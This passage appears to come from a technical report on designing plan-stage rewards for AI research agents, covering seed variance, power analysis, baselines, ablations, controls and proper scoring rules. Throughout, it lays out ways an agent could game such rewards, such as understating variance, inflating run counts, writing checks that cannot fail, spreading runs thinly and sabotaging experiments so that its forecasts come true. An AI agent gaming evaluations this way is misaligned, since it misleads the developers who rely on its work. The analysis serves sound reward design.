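In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 setups on 500 software problems. They did not retrain the models, so all the variation came from the agents' attempts. Within each setup, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model choose its most probable token every time, did not remove the variation. Two attempts at one problem were identical for 93 tokens, then diverged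 over a small difference in wording, and only one succeeded.

Retraining the model adds more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, across fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed, the variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the number of seeds depends heavily on the measure of unfairness.

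| Work | What changed between runs | Standard deviation | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | The agent's attempts, with the same model | 0.7 to 1.8 points | 9 to detect 2 points, 36 to detect 1 point (at 1.5 points) |
| *What Broke & Why* | The training seed | About 5 points | 16 to detect 5 points, 44 to detect 3, 99 to detect 2 |
| *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* | The training seed | 0.108 to 1.219, in each measure's own units | 1 to 94 to detect a difference of 0.5 |

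These figures use the normal approximation, so the smallest ones are too low. One run per arm would be enough only if the researchers already knew the standard deviation. The figures of 99 and 94 are well beyond normal practice. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs by power analysis, but note that most researchers still run an agent once per task.

### Why "at least five seeds" is a poor item

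A program could easily check whether a plan has at least five seeds per condition, but five is an arbitrary number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings into two groups of five and found that the groups' learning curves differed significantly, with an average p-value of 0.0016. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two sets of five runs of the same algorithm.

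The right number of seeds depends on how much results vary from seed to seed. The table below shows this for an effect of 3 points and a two-sided t-test at the 5% level.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per arm for 80% power | Power with five runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 98% |
| 2 points | 9 | 55% |
| 5 points | 45 | 13% |

The fixed rule gives all three plans the same credit. An agent trained on it would learn to write "five seeds" everywhere, which wastes computing power in the first case and leaves the experiment close to useless in the third. A better item is "The plan has enough runs for 90% power to detect the smallest effect of interest." A program can still score it, and the required number of runs depends on the experiment. The item should give no extra credit above the threshold, so that the agent has no reason to add seeds instead of a missing control.

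### How an agent could game the power calculation

The better item is only as reliable as its inputs. If the agent writes that it expects a 6-point reduction instead of a 3-point one, the formula gives 2 runs per arm instead of 7. Halving the standard deviation has the same effect. Neither number looks suspicious on its own, and training would make such plans more common, as it would plans that exploit any other weakness in the scoring.

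The effect size should come from the task wherever possible. PCI Registered Reports asks authors to base their power analysis on the lowest available or meaningful estimate, because publication bias inflates published effects. The smallest effect of interest can also differ from the effect the agent predicts. If the agent predicts a 6-point reduction but a 3-point reduction would still justify using the penalty, the experiment has to be able to detect 3 points.

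If the agent chooses its own question, it also has to propose this number. A grader can then judge the reason for it, such as the drawbacks of the penalty or the harm from each endorsed mistake. "Improvements in this field are usually about 6 points" is a poor reason because it describes what others have published, not what would matter. The developer could also cap the number for each measure, so that the agent cannot use a persuasive justification to lower the required number of runs too far.

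The standard deviation can come from a logged pilot, a small set of runs before the main experiment, but small pilots are unreliable. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a comparison needs 17 runs per arm, but a somewhat unlucky researcher who estimates the standard deviation from five pilot runs would choose 7. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a larger sample than the calculation prescribes. For normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from six runs is 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. Because the required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, the true requirement could be six times the calculated one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against concluding from a few runs that variance is low, especially when an algorithm occasionally fails badly, because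 a small sample is likely to miss the failures.

Twenty pilot runs would use two-thirds of the sycophancy experiment's budget. It would be more efficient for the developer to measure the variation once, over many runs of the ordinary model, and have the scoring program look it up. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) took a similar approach, repeating runs for five tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) and combining the five estimates of seed variation.

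A stored value is only valid for similar experiments. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* reports that moving from the 460-hour setting to the 960-hour setting cut one requirement from five seeds to one, and concludes that researchers should estimate the variation separately for each setting. The penalty could also make training less stable. To handle this, the developer could use the larger of the stored value and the pilot estimate, so that a pilot that happens to show little variation cannot reduce the requirement.

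The agent could also inflate the number of runs by training one model, testing it ten times and reporting ten runs. The results would vary less than those from ten separately trained models, because they would leave out the variation from training. The program should therefore count training runs.

### Multiple comparisons and early stopping

The 5% false positive rate applies to a single test. If an agent tests a useless penalty on five independent measures, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, point out that searching over training settings for a good result creates the same problem, and suggest that researchers state the range of settings in advance.

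The simplest remedy is to name one primary comparison, as the precise plan does. If several comparisons matter equally, the agent can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, each has to be significant at the 1% level, and the sycophancy experiment needs 11 runs per arm instead of 7, according to the formula. The program has to use this stricter threshold when it calculates power, or the agent could add measures without lowering its calculated power.

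Bonferroni can be too strict for large exploratory studies. The tokenizer researchers instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. A program can check that a plan names a correction and applies it to every planned test.

Looking at the results early also raises the error rate. An agent that tests for significance at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. PCI allows authors to look early if they state in advance when they will look, how they will correct for it and when they will stop. For example, the agent could analyze the results after 6 runs per arm and again after 12, using a significance threshold of about 2.9% each time to keep the overall false positive rate near 5%. If the penalty has a large effect, the agent can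 stop after 6 runs per arm and skip the remaining 12 training runs.

An agent can also choose which score to report from a single training run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that some papers reported the best score from any point in training, while others reported the final score. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, this choice changed scores by more than the real differences between the algorithms. A plan should therefore specify when the agent measures each model, as well as how many models it trains.

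### Making a null result informative

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that an effect is absent, because the experiment may have been too small to detect it. An agent that reports "no significant difference" from three runs per arm has learned very little, but a reward that accepts every null result would give it the same score as an agent that ran a thorough test.

The confidence interval distinguishes these cases. With 12 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval extends about 1.7 points on either side of the estimate. If the penalty does nothing, there is a 94% chance that the whole interval stays below 3 points, which rules out a useful reduction. This matches the plan's power to detect a true 3-point effect, because in both calculations the interval must exclude a value 3 points from the true effect. With three runs per arm, the interval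 extends about 4.5 points either way, and the chance of ruling out a useful reduction falls to 29%.

PCI recommends that authors who want to show that an effect is absent plan a test for its absence. One option is an equivalence test, in which they set limits in advance, such as 3 points in either direction, and conclude that any effect is negligible if the confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside them. This is usually a 90% interval, which corresponds to a 5% error rate at each limit.

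The other option is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The plan has to specify which effect sizes the theory predicts. This can also be gamed, because a theory that spreads its predictions over implausibly large effects will predict small ones badly, and the Bayes factor will then favor the hypothesis of no effect. If the agent plans to keep adding runs until the Bayes factor is convincing, PCI also requires a maximum sample size. The reviewers then consider whether an inconclusive result at that size would still be useful.

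If the agent plans to estimate an effect instead of testing a hypothesis, a program can check the planned precision. To estimate the change in sycophancy to within 1.5 points either way, the agent would need about 15 runs per arm.

PCI applies these standards only to the plan, and a plan-stage reward should do the same. If a well-powered experiment produces a wide interval, the agent should keep its reward and report that the result is inconclusive.

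### When the budget is too small

If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 points instead of 2, the sycophancy experiment would need 45 runs per arm for 80% power, or 90 in total, but the budget is 30 runs. Having too few runs is common. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on the Atari benchmark and found that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs for reliable median scores, while most papers had three to ten.

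If the budget rules out adequate power, every plan with accurate inputs fails the power item. The agent could then raise its reward only by misstating the inputs, so the item would encourage the behavior it was meant to prevent. The developer needs some way to reward good plans that have small budgets.

The agent can start by reducing noise with more test questions and more answers per question. This usually takes much less compute than adding training runs, but it doesn't reduce variation from training. The agent can also give both arms the same seeds and data order and compare the runs in pairs. Pairing halves the number of runs needed if paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, but doesn't reduce it if they are uncorrelated.

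Another method is to test several changes in the same runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 versions of a small language model, each with a different combination of design choices. Most versions had two runs, but each comparison set half the versions against the other half, so there were 16 runs on each side. The researchers also combined the variation within all 16 versions into one estimate of the noise. This assumes that every version is equally noisy, which is doubtful if one trains badly. The method doesn't help an agent that has only one change to test.

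Agarwal and colleagues advise researchers with few runs to report intervals instead of single scores. They also recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which varies much less than the median. The interquartile mean would be a poor choice if the penalty sometimes made training fail completely, because it could drop the failed runs.

If none of this is enough, the agent can narrow its claim. With a standard deviation of 5 points and 12 runs per arm, the experiment has 80% power to detect a reduction of about 6 points. The agent could state this limit, agree not to interpret a null result as evidence against smaller effects, and label the experiment exploratory. PCI sets no minimum for statistical power, but reviewers can reject a study they consider too weak. The experiment may still be worth running if a 6-point reduction is plausible. Otherwise, the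 best plan may be to use a smaller model that the agent can train 90 times, or not to run the experiment.

A reward could reflect this by comparing the plan's power with the highest power the budget allows, and giving partial credit to a plan that comes close and states what it cannot detect. The program should calculate that maximum from the task, because an agent that could choose the model might pick one that needs so much compute that the budget allows only three runs, and get the credit without doing a useful experiment. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule in training, so it is unclear whether agents would learn to plan within a small budget or to look for tasks where the standard is lower.

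## Baselines, ablations and controls

If the agent compares a model trained with the sycophancy penalty to a badly trained model without it, running more seeds makes the estimate more precise but still misleading. Besides including enough runs, the plan has to show that the comparison is fair, that the agent would attribute any effect to the right cause, and that the experiment could detect an effect if there is one.

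### Baselines

A good plan names the strongest known competitor and gives it the same chance to do well as the new method. In the sycophancy experiment, comparing against only the ordinary model, trained without the penalty, can show that the penalty has an effect but not that anyone should use it. A developer could instead give the ordinary model a standing instruction to correct mistaken users, and if that works as well, the penalty is unnecessary. The agent can test the instruction on the ordinary models it has already trained, so this stronger baseline requires no extra training runs.

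Whether a baseline gets a fair chance depends mainly on tuning, the search for good training settings. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the model's parameters. The best learning rate differs between methods, so using the same one for the baseline and the proposed method is not enough to make the comparison fair.

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can distort a comparison. They studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a language model with fewer resources by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA and reported large improvements, including 37% for one variant on commonsense reasoning. But of 64 papers on such variants, 46 gave results for only one learning rate.

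Lee and colleagues compared nine variants with plain LoRA, trying up to 16 learning rates. When they fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on math, the best and worst of the ten methods differed by only 0.84 percentage points. They also tested four of the variants on three larger models, where the gaps between methods ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points.

Their results for one of these models, Gemma-3-1B, show how the choice of learning rate can create a gain. The table gives the model's accuracy on math problems with plain LoRA and with PiSSA, a LoRA variant that initializes its matrices differently.

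| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 for both | 9.12% | 13.67% | +4.55 points |
| 0.0002 for both (best for PiSSA) | 17.54% | 20.68% | +3.14 points |
| 0.00063 for both (best for LoRA) | 20.46% | 19.11% | −1.35 points |
| Each method's own best | 20.46% | 20.68% | +0.22 points |

A researcher who tuned PiSSA and then used the same learning rate for LoRA would report a gain of about 3 points. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method removes almost all of that gain. The remaining 0.22 points could easily be due to chance, because each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.8 points either way, so PiSSA could still have a small real advantage.

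Lee and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters and left some settings untuned, such as how the learning rate changes during training. They also note a reported gain of about 2%, after a thorough search over learning rates, for at least one variant they did not test. However, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found a similar pattern. At a very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on a set of math problems, compared with 52.82% for plain LoRA, but such gains often disappeared in a wider search. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, which makes up for a learning rate that is too low.

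Poorly tuned baselines have also exaggerated gains in research on optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. Researchers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that several of these researchers had used the same poorly tuned AdamW settings. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

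Some gains survive fair tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a newer optimizer, MuonH, keeps a 20–30% speedup over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and that its advantage grows with longer training. A reward for fair baselines would let an agent report such a gain without rewarding the gain itself.

A program can check much of a tuning plan by counting the tuning runs for each method and confirming that the agent will choose settings by the same rule for every method, using questions that are not in the final test. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, including the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size, and calls for comparable tuning budgets. A grader could use a list like this to look for omissions. The grader also has to judge whether the competitor named in the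 plan is the strongest, which requires current knowledge of the field.

Even with equal budgets, one method can be tuned better than another. Suppose an agent gives LoRA and PiSSA the same number of trials and searches learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0002 for both. The range includes PiSSA's best value but stops short of LoRA's, so PiSSA's false 3-point gain returns. The plan should commit the agent to widening the range whenever the best value found is at its edge. The agent cannot safely copy the range from another task, because *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) found that the best learning-rate ranges for different tasks often don't overlap.

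A new method may also have settings that the baseline lacks, such as the strength of the sycophancy penalty. Trying several strengths gives the new method more chances to score well by luck. The agent can avoid this by giving both methods the same total number of tuning runs, then rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds for the final comparison.

Even a good tuning plan can produce a weak baseline if the code has a fault. Wen and colleagues describe earlier research on the Sophia optimizer, in which the researchers tuned the learning rate of the baseline, AdamW. But their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, Sophia had no significant speed advantage on models under 0.5 billion parameters. The original tuning plan would have received full marks under a plan-stage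 reward.

### Ablations

An ablation tests a claim about why a method works. For each component the agent says is important, the plan should include a version of the method without that component and state which result would show that it is unnecessary.

The sycophancy penalty, for example, has to distinguish mistaken claims from correct ones. The agent might claim that this distinction keeps the model from becoming merely disagreeable. It can test this by training another model with a penalty on all agreement, even with correct claims. If that model contradicts users who are right no more often than the model trained with the distinction, the distinction is unnecessary. The agent needs to measure how often each model contradicts users who are right, a measurement the precise plan left out.

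A program can check that every claimed cause has an ablation and that the ablation's settings differ from the full method's only where intended, but a grader has to judge whether the change tests the claim. For example, removing a component might also shorten training, which could itself lower the score. The ablated version may also need its own tuning, because settings chosen for the full method can put it at a disadvantage.

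Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, tested how well language models plan ablations. Their benchmark has two tasks:

- In AuthorAblation, the model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations. The answer key consists of 230 ablations that the authors of 83 papers reported.
- In ReviewerAblation, the model reads one of 350 full conference submissions and proposes up to two missing ablations. The answer key consists of suggestions from the submission's reviewers.

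Three language models vote on whether each proposal matches the key. Abramovich and Chechik compared these votes with human labels and found a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated precision (the share of proposals that match the key), recall (the share of the key that the proposals cover) and F1, which combines the two.

The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.33 precision, 0.45 recall and 0.35 F1 across the two tasks. It scored higher on AuthorAblation (F1 of 0.39) than on ReviewerAblation (0.31). Giving the models tools and letting them work in several steps did not help. In a small comparison on AuthorAblation, ten machine learning PhD students each planned ablations for one paper and reached an F1 of about 0.65, compared with about 0.42 for GPT-5.4.

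Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a useful replacement. When they suggested changing a component, they often only varied a numerical setting. For example, a model might propose testing the sycophancy penalty at three strengths. Those tests would show how sensitive the method is to the penalty's strength, but not whether distinguishing right from mistaken users matters. A rubric item such as "The plan includes at least three ablations" would give credit for all three tests. A better item would require the agent to name the claim that each ablation could disprove.

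### Controls and other quality checks

Controls check whether the experiment itself works. PCI Registered Reports accepts that some studies cannot include outcome-neutral checks. Machine learning experiments usually can, often with little extra work.

The precise plan's positive control, which tells the ordinary model to agree with users, tests the questions but not the training code. To test the code, the agent can reverse the penalty so that training rewards the model for endorsing mistaken claims. If sycophancy doesn't rise, the code is probably not applying the penalty properly, and a null result in the main experiment would be weak evidence about the penalty itself. Reproducing a published baseline score is also a useful check and might have exposed a problem like the one in the Sophia code.

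A negative control is a case in which the experiment should find nothing. The agent could have the scoring model grade answers to questions in which the user made no claim. There is nothing to endorse, so if the scoring model marks 5% of these answers as endorsements, the sycophancy measure is unreliable.

Researchers can use shuffled labels as a negative control for a classifier. They randomly reassign the labels across the whole dataset, then rerun the entire procedure. The labels no longer have any real relationship to the inputs, so accuracy on the test examples should be no better than chance. Higher accuracy suggests data leakage, meaning information about the test labels reached the model during training. This could happen if the researchers used the full dataset to choose the model's inputs before setting aside the test examples.

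Shuffling the labels does not catch every leak. If the same example was in both the training and test data before the shuffle, the two copies will usually get different random labels, so the model gains nothing from having seen one of them. A program needs to search for these duplicates separately. In the sycophancy experiment, it could look for long runs of words that appear in both the training conversations and the test questions, though it would miss a reworded version of the same claim.

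Leakage from a language model's original training data is harder to rule out, because the agent usually can't inspect that data. The agent can compare results on material from before and after the model's training cutoff. Abramovich and Chechik did this for six models and found only a weak correlation (0.35) between the models' scores and whether a paper came out before or after the cutoff.

The agent also needs to avoid floor and ceiling effects, where scores are too close to the minimum or maximum to show a difference. If the ordinary model endorsed only 2% of mistaken claims, the penalty could not lower the rate by 3 points. Lee and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-1B include a floor effect. In the same table as the LoRA and PiSSA figures, and at the same batch size, all five methods scored below 0.4% at the highest learning rate. A researcher who compared them only at that setting would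 find almost no difference, because training had failed for all of them.

A program can look for numerical pass marks and verify that the expected baseline score leaves enough room for the smallest effect of interest. But an agent can earn these points with checks that almost never fail, such as "Training loss must decrease." It could also write a check that depends on the hypothesis, such as "The penalty must lower sycophancy on at least one test," and then call the experiment invalid whenever the penalty didn't work.

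A rubric could require the agent to name the fault that each check would expose. The developer could also keep a small collection of deliberately broken experiments, including one in which the code never applies the intended penalty and one with test questions in the training data. A check would earn credit only if it flagged the experiment with the matching fault. This is only a proposal, and it would work best for faults common to many experiments.

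### Published experiments as an answer key

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, introduced SCOPE, a benchmark that covers whole experiment plans. They took 300 papers from three major machine learning conferences, choosing those with the most popular code repositories. A model receives a paper's research question, related work and method, and then designs the experiments. The language model GPT-5.2 compares the plan with the published one and gives up to 5 points for each of six dimensions:

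- the main experiment
- ablations
- additional analyses
- datasets
- baselines
- measures of performance

The mean score was 14.81 out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 18.62, and Grok-4 lowest, at 12.55. Models were better at choosing types of experiments than at filling in the details. Their combined score for datasets, baselines and measures averaged 2.78 points below their score for the other three dimensions. Web search did not significantly change the total for five of the seven main models, and it lowered GPT-5.2's score from 18.22 to 16.77.

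Liu and colleagues then built a workflow that chooses datasets and baselines in a separate stage before designing the experiments. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 20.47, but the gap between the two halves of the plan remained. Newer models than those tested in SCOPE and AblationBench are now available and may do better.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. When GPT-5.2 scores the types of experiments, it treats dataset and baseline names as placeholders and accepts any sensible choice. When it scores the datasets and baselines themselves, it compares them with those in the paper, so a model that picks a different but equally good dataset can lose points only in this second part. GPT-5.2 was also slightly stricter than a human expert about datasets and baselines. Of the six dimensions, the two agreed least on baselines, with a weighted kappa of 0.726.

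In SCOPE, a fatal flaw, such as inventing a dataset or baseline, using a measure that doesn't fit the task, or breaking a stated constraint, reduces the score for the affected dimension to zero. This is a weaker penalty than setting the whole reward to zero, because a plan that compares the new method with an invented competitor loses at most the 5 points for baselines and could still get 25 out of 30.

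Both SCOPE and AblationBench assume that the published experiments are the right ones. This gives the grader a definite standard for comparing plans, but it can penalize valid alternatives. Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the answer key and another 7 were valuable but missing from it. Grading by the key would therefore mark about one in nine useful proposals as wrong. GPT-5.4 matched the key more often on these papers than on the main test set, so the proportion could be higher elsewhere. It would probably also grow as models learned to propose better experiments.

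SCOPE accepts reasonable substitutes for less important datasets and baselines, and a plan can earn the full 5 points by improving on the paper. But its rule for baselines is ambiguous. A plan must include all the key baselines to get 5 points, yet the rubric also suggests replacing a weak baseline with a stronger one. If the weak baseline is a key one, a grader could either reward or penalize the replacement.

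A more serious problem is that published designs can be poor. If 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants used only one learning rate, an answer key built from those papers would not require separate tuning. A model trained on it would learn what researchers usually do, including their mistakes. SCOPE has no separate dimension for tuning or controls, so a plan with a high score could lack both.

The published design is also not results-blind. Researchers may have added an ablation because early results looked promising, or dropped one that made their method look unnecessary. In SCOPE, the research summary given to the model can even include the paper's key findings. A Stage 1 reviewer would have neither a design shaped by results nor the findings themselves.

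A training reward would be safer if it used published experiments as examples of acceptable answers instead of a complete list. A plan could get credit for proposing an experiment that matches a published one, and a second grader that has not seen the paper could judge whether each unmatched experiment could disprove the claim it is meant to test. Grading this way would be slower and less consistent than matching, and developers would need to compare the second grader's scores with those of human experts before using it in training.

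### Dividing 30 training runs

Every extra baseline, ablation or control that requires training leaves fewer runs for the main comparison. The precise plan had no ablation, and its positive control did not test the training code. The agent could instead divide the 30 runs as follows:

| Part of the experiment | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 16 | 8 with the penalty and 8 without it |
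| Ablation | 8 | A penalty on all agreement, compared with the 8 full-penalty runs |
| Pilot | 4 | 2 learning rates for the penalty and 2 for the ordinary model |
| Positive control | 2 | A reversed penalty that rewards endorsement |

The ablation needs only one new set of runs because it reuses the full-penalty runs from the main comparison. The agent can also wait for the main result and skip the ablation's 8 runs if the penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy, since there would be no benefit to explain.

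Two runs are enough for the positive control because its effect should be large. If the reversed penalty raises the endorsement rate by 15 points, the average of two runs will almost certainly be at least 10 points above the average for the ordinary model. But two learning rates per method are far fewer than Lee and colleagues tried. The developer could help by supplying good starting settings or letting the agent do more of the tuning on a smaller model.

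This plan has just under 80% power to detect a 3-point reduction, so it would fail the earlier rubric item that requires 90%. Reaching 90% would take 11 runs per arm, which would leave 8 runs for the ablation and none for the pilot or the positive control. The developer has to decide whether the extra power is worth more than those two checks.

A rubric that only counts experiments would ignore this tradeoff. If it gave one point for each main comparison, ablation, control and pilot, an agent could divide its 30 runs among ten conditions with three runs each: the ordinary model, the full penalty, six ablations, a positive control and a negative control.

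| | Concentrated plan | Thin plan |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the number of experiments | 4 | 9 |
| Power to detect a 3-point effect in the main comparison | About 80% | 29% |
| Chance of missing a 3-point effect in an ablation | About 20% | 71% |

The thin plan scores more than twice as high, but it would probably miss a useful effect of the penalty. Its ablations could be even more misleading. Even if removing each of the six components made the results 3 points worse, the agent would find no significant difference for about four of them and might conclude they were unnecessary.

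The developer needs to set a minimum power below which a comparison earns no credit. Multiplying each comparison's credit by its power is not enough, because the thin plan would still score higher. Its seven comparisons, with 29% power each, would earn about 2.0 points, while the concentrated plan would earn about 1.6 for its main comparison and its ablation. With a minimum of 75%, the concentrated plan would get credit for both comparisons and the thin plan for none. The rubric should also require an ablation of the main claimed cause, or the agent could meet the minimum by using all its runs for the main comparison.

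A strict minimum of 80% power would reject the concentrated plan, which falls short by less than half a percentage point. The agent could fix this without adding to the 24 runs by making more of them full-penalty runs, which count in both comparisons. With 10 full-penalty runs, 7 ordinary runs and 7 ablation runs, both comparisons have about 81% power.

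## Stated predictions

A plan can also include the agent's forecast of the result. For the sycophancy experiment, the agent might state a 70% probability that the penalty will lower the endorsement rate. Before the run, a grader can check whether the agent made a prediction, whether it is precise, and whether the plan explains what each possible result would mean. The grader can score the prediction's accuracy only after the experiment finishes.

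Registered Reports don't reward authors for predicting results correctly. A developer might still want to reward a research agent for accurate predictions, because an agent that can reliably predict an experiment's result can skip that experiment.

### Checks before the run

The prediction "There is a 70% probability that the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction will be above zero" is precise enough for a program to compare with the planned analysis, whereas "The penalty should help" is too vague to score. The agent has to predict the measured result, because nobody observes the true effect. The probability of a significant reduction differs from the probability that the penalty works. If the agent is 90% sure that the penalty produces a 3-point reduction and otherwise expects no effect, the precise plan's 94% power makes the probability of a significant reduction about 85%.

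The agent can also assign a probability to each of the four readings in the precise plan. A program can check that these add up to 100%, and can calculate from the design how likely each reading would be if the penalty did nothing or if it worked:

| Reading | No effect | 3-point reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty lowers sycophancy | 2.5% | 94% |
| Any reduction is too small to matter | 91% | 2% |
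| Inconclusive | 4% | 4% |
| The penalty increases sycophancy | 2.5% | Under 0.1% |

This calculation exposes readings that would almost never apply. An agent could write that the penalty has failed if sycophancy rises by 20 points, which would almost never happen even if the penalty were useless. The program would show a probability near zero in both columns. A grader still has to check that at least one likely reading would count against the claim, because the vague plan had no such reading.

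The readings also depend on the outcome-neutral checks. PCI Registered Reports asks authors to list the tests of their assumptions, such as positive controls, as hypotheses in the study design template. In the sycophancy experiment, the agent could add a rule that none of the four readings applies if telling the ordinary model to agree does not raise the endorsement rate by at least 10 points. Without this rule, the agent could blame the test questions for a null result but ignore the same fault after a favorable one.

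### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a loss. It is proper if a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by stating the probability it actually believes, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If q is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the loss is:

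(q − x)²

A stated 70% costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. If the agent really believes 70%, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% instead would cost 0.01 or 0.81, for an expected loss of 0.25. In general, if the true probability is p, the expected loss is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Honesty reduces the first term to zero. The second term is the unavoidable uncertainty about the event.

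Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the developer used the plain distance between q and x, an agent that believed the probability was 70% would do best to state 100%, because its expected loss would fall from 0.42 to 0.30. The logarithmic score, −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to what happened, is strictly proper, but it is infinite if the agent gave that outcome a probability of zero. A developer would therefore have to cap it, and agents might then exaggerate near the cap.

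GRPO can also make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose two rollouts contain the same plan, one with a 70% forecast and one with 90%, and the developer runs the experiment once. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. The 90% forecast gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70%, its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training reinforces the exaggerated forecast. If the developer subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the 70% forecast gets the higher advantage on average. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, leave out this division when they train a model to propose experiments, though for a different reason.

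### Why accuracy alone rewards obvious experiments

A proper scoring rule gives the agent a reason to state its honest prediction for a given experiment, but an agent that chooses its own experiments can also lower its loss by choosing predictable ones. The next table gives an honest forecaster's expected Brier loss and the entropy, which is the uncertainty about the result in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit).

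| Honest probability | Expected Brier loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 bit |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 bits |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |

An agent that tests whether a model gets worse without most of its training data can state 99% and lose almost nothing. If it tests a penalty that might not work, it loses about 21 times as much on average, even if its forecast is honest. Assigning the research question does not fully solve this, because the agent could still predict something trivial, such as a reduction of less than 25 points. The developer therefore also has to specify which event the agent predicts, for example by requiring a probability for each of the four readings.

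The agent may also be able to make its prediction come true. If it has stated a 90% probability of a null result, it can produce one by tuning the penalty badly. Proper scoring rules assume the forecaster has no influence on the event, so a separate agent should run the experiment, or the developer should lock enough of the code in advance to remove that influence.

An accuracy reward ignores whether the result is favorable. An agent that correctly predicts that the penalty will fail gets the same reward as one that correctly predicts that it will work. But the reward depends on the result, so it is not strictly results-blind. Two agents could submit identical plans with the same honest 70% forecast, and one would lose 0.09 and the other 0.49 because their seeds differed. A Stage 1 reviewer would have judged both plans the same. The developer would therefore have to keep the accuracy reward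 separate from the plan-stage reward and add it, if at all, after the run.

### Comparing the agent with a reference forecaster

One way to stop rewarding obvious predictions is to pay for skill, meaning how much the agent's forecast improves on that of a reference forecaster. If the reference states r, the reward is:

(r − x)² − (q − x)²

For an honest agent with an accurate probability p, the expected reward is (r − p)², where r is the reference's probability. If the agent and the reference both state 99%, the agent earns nothing. But the reference has to be well informed. Against a reference that always states 50%, a 99% forecast earns 0.24 on average and a 70% forecast only 0.04, so the agent would again prefer obvious experiments.

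Forecasters often report skill as one minus the ratio of the agent's loss to the reference's loss. This works when both losses are averaged over many forecasts, but calculating the ratio separately for each experiment makes the score improper. Suppose the agent believes 70% and the reference states 30%. The reference's loss is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the agent's loss count over five times as much when the event doesn't happen. The agent then gets its best expected score by stating 30% instead of the 70% it believes. Subtracting the agent's loss from the reference's loss, instead of dividing, avoids the problem.

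Rewarding the difference still has two faults. An agent can earn more by finding topics that the reference forecasts poorly, or by running a pilot that the reference has no access to. And if both forecasters honestly state 50%, the expected reward is zero, so a good experiment on a completely open question earns no more than one with an obvious answer.

### Information gain

Expected information gain addresses the second fault. It is the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis, on average over its possible results:

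Expected information gain = H(hypothesis) − average H(hypothesis after the result)

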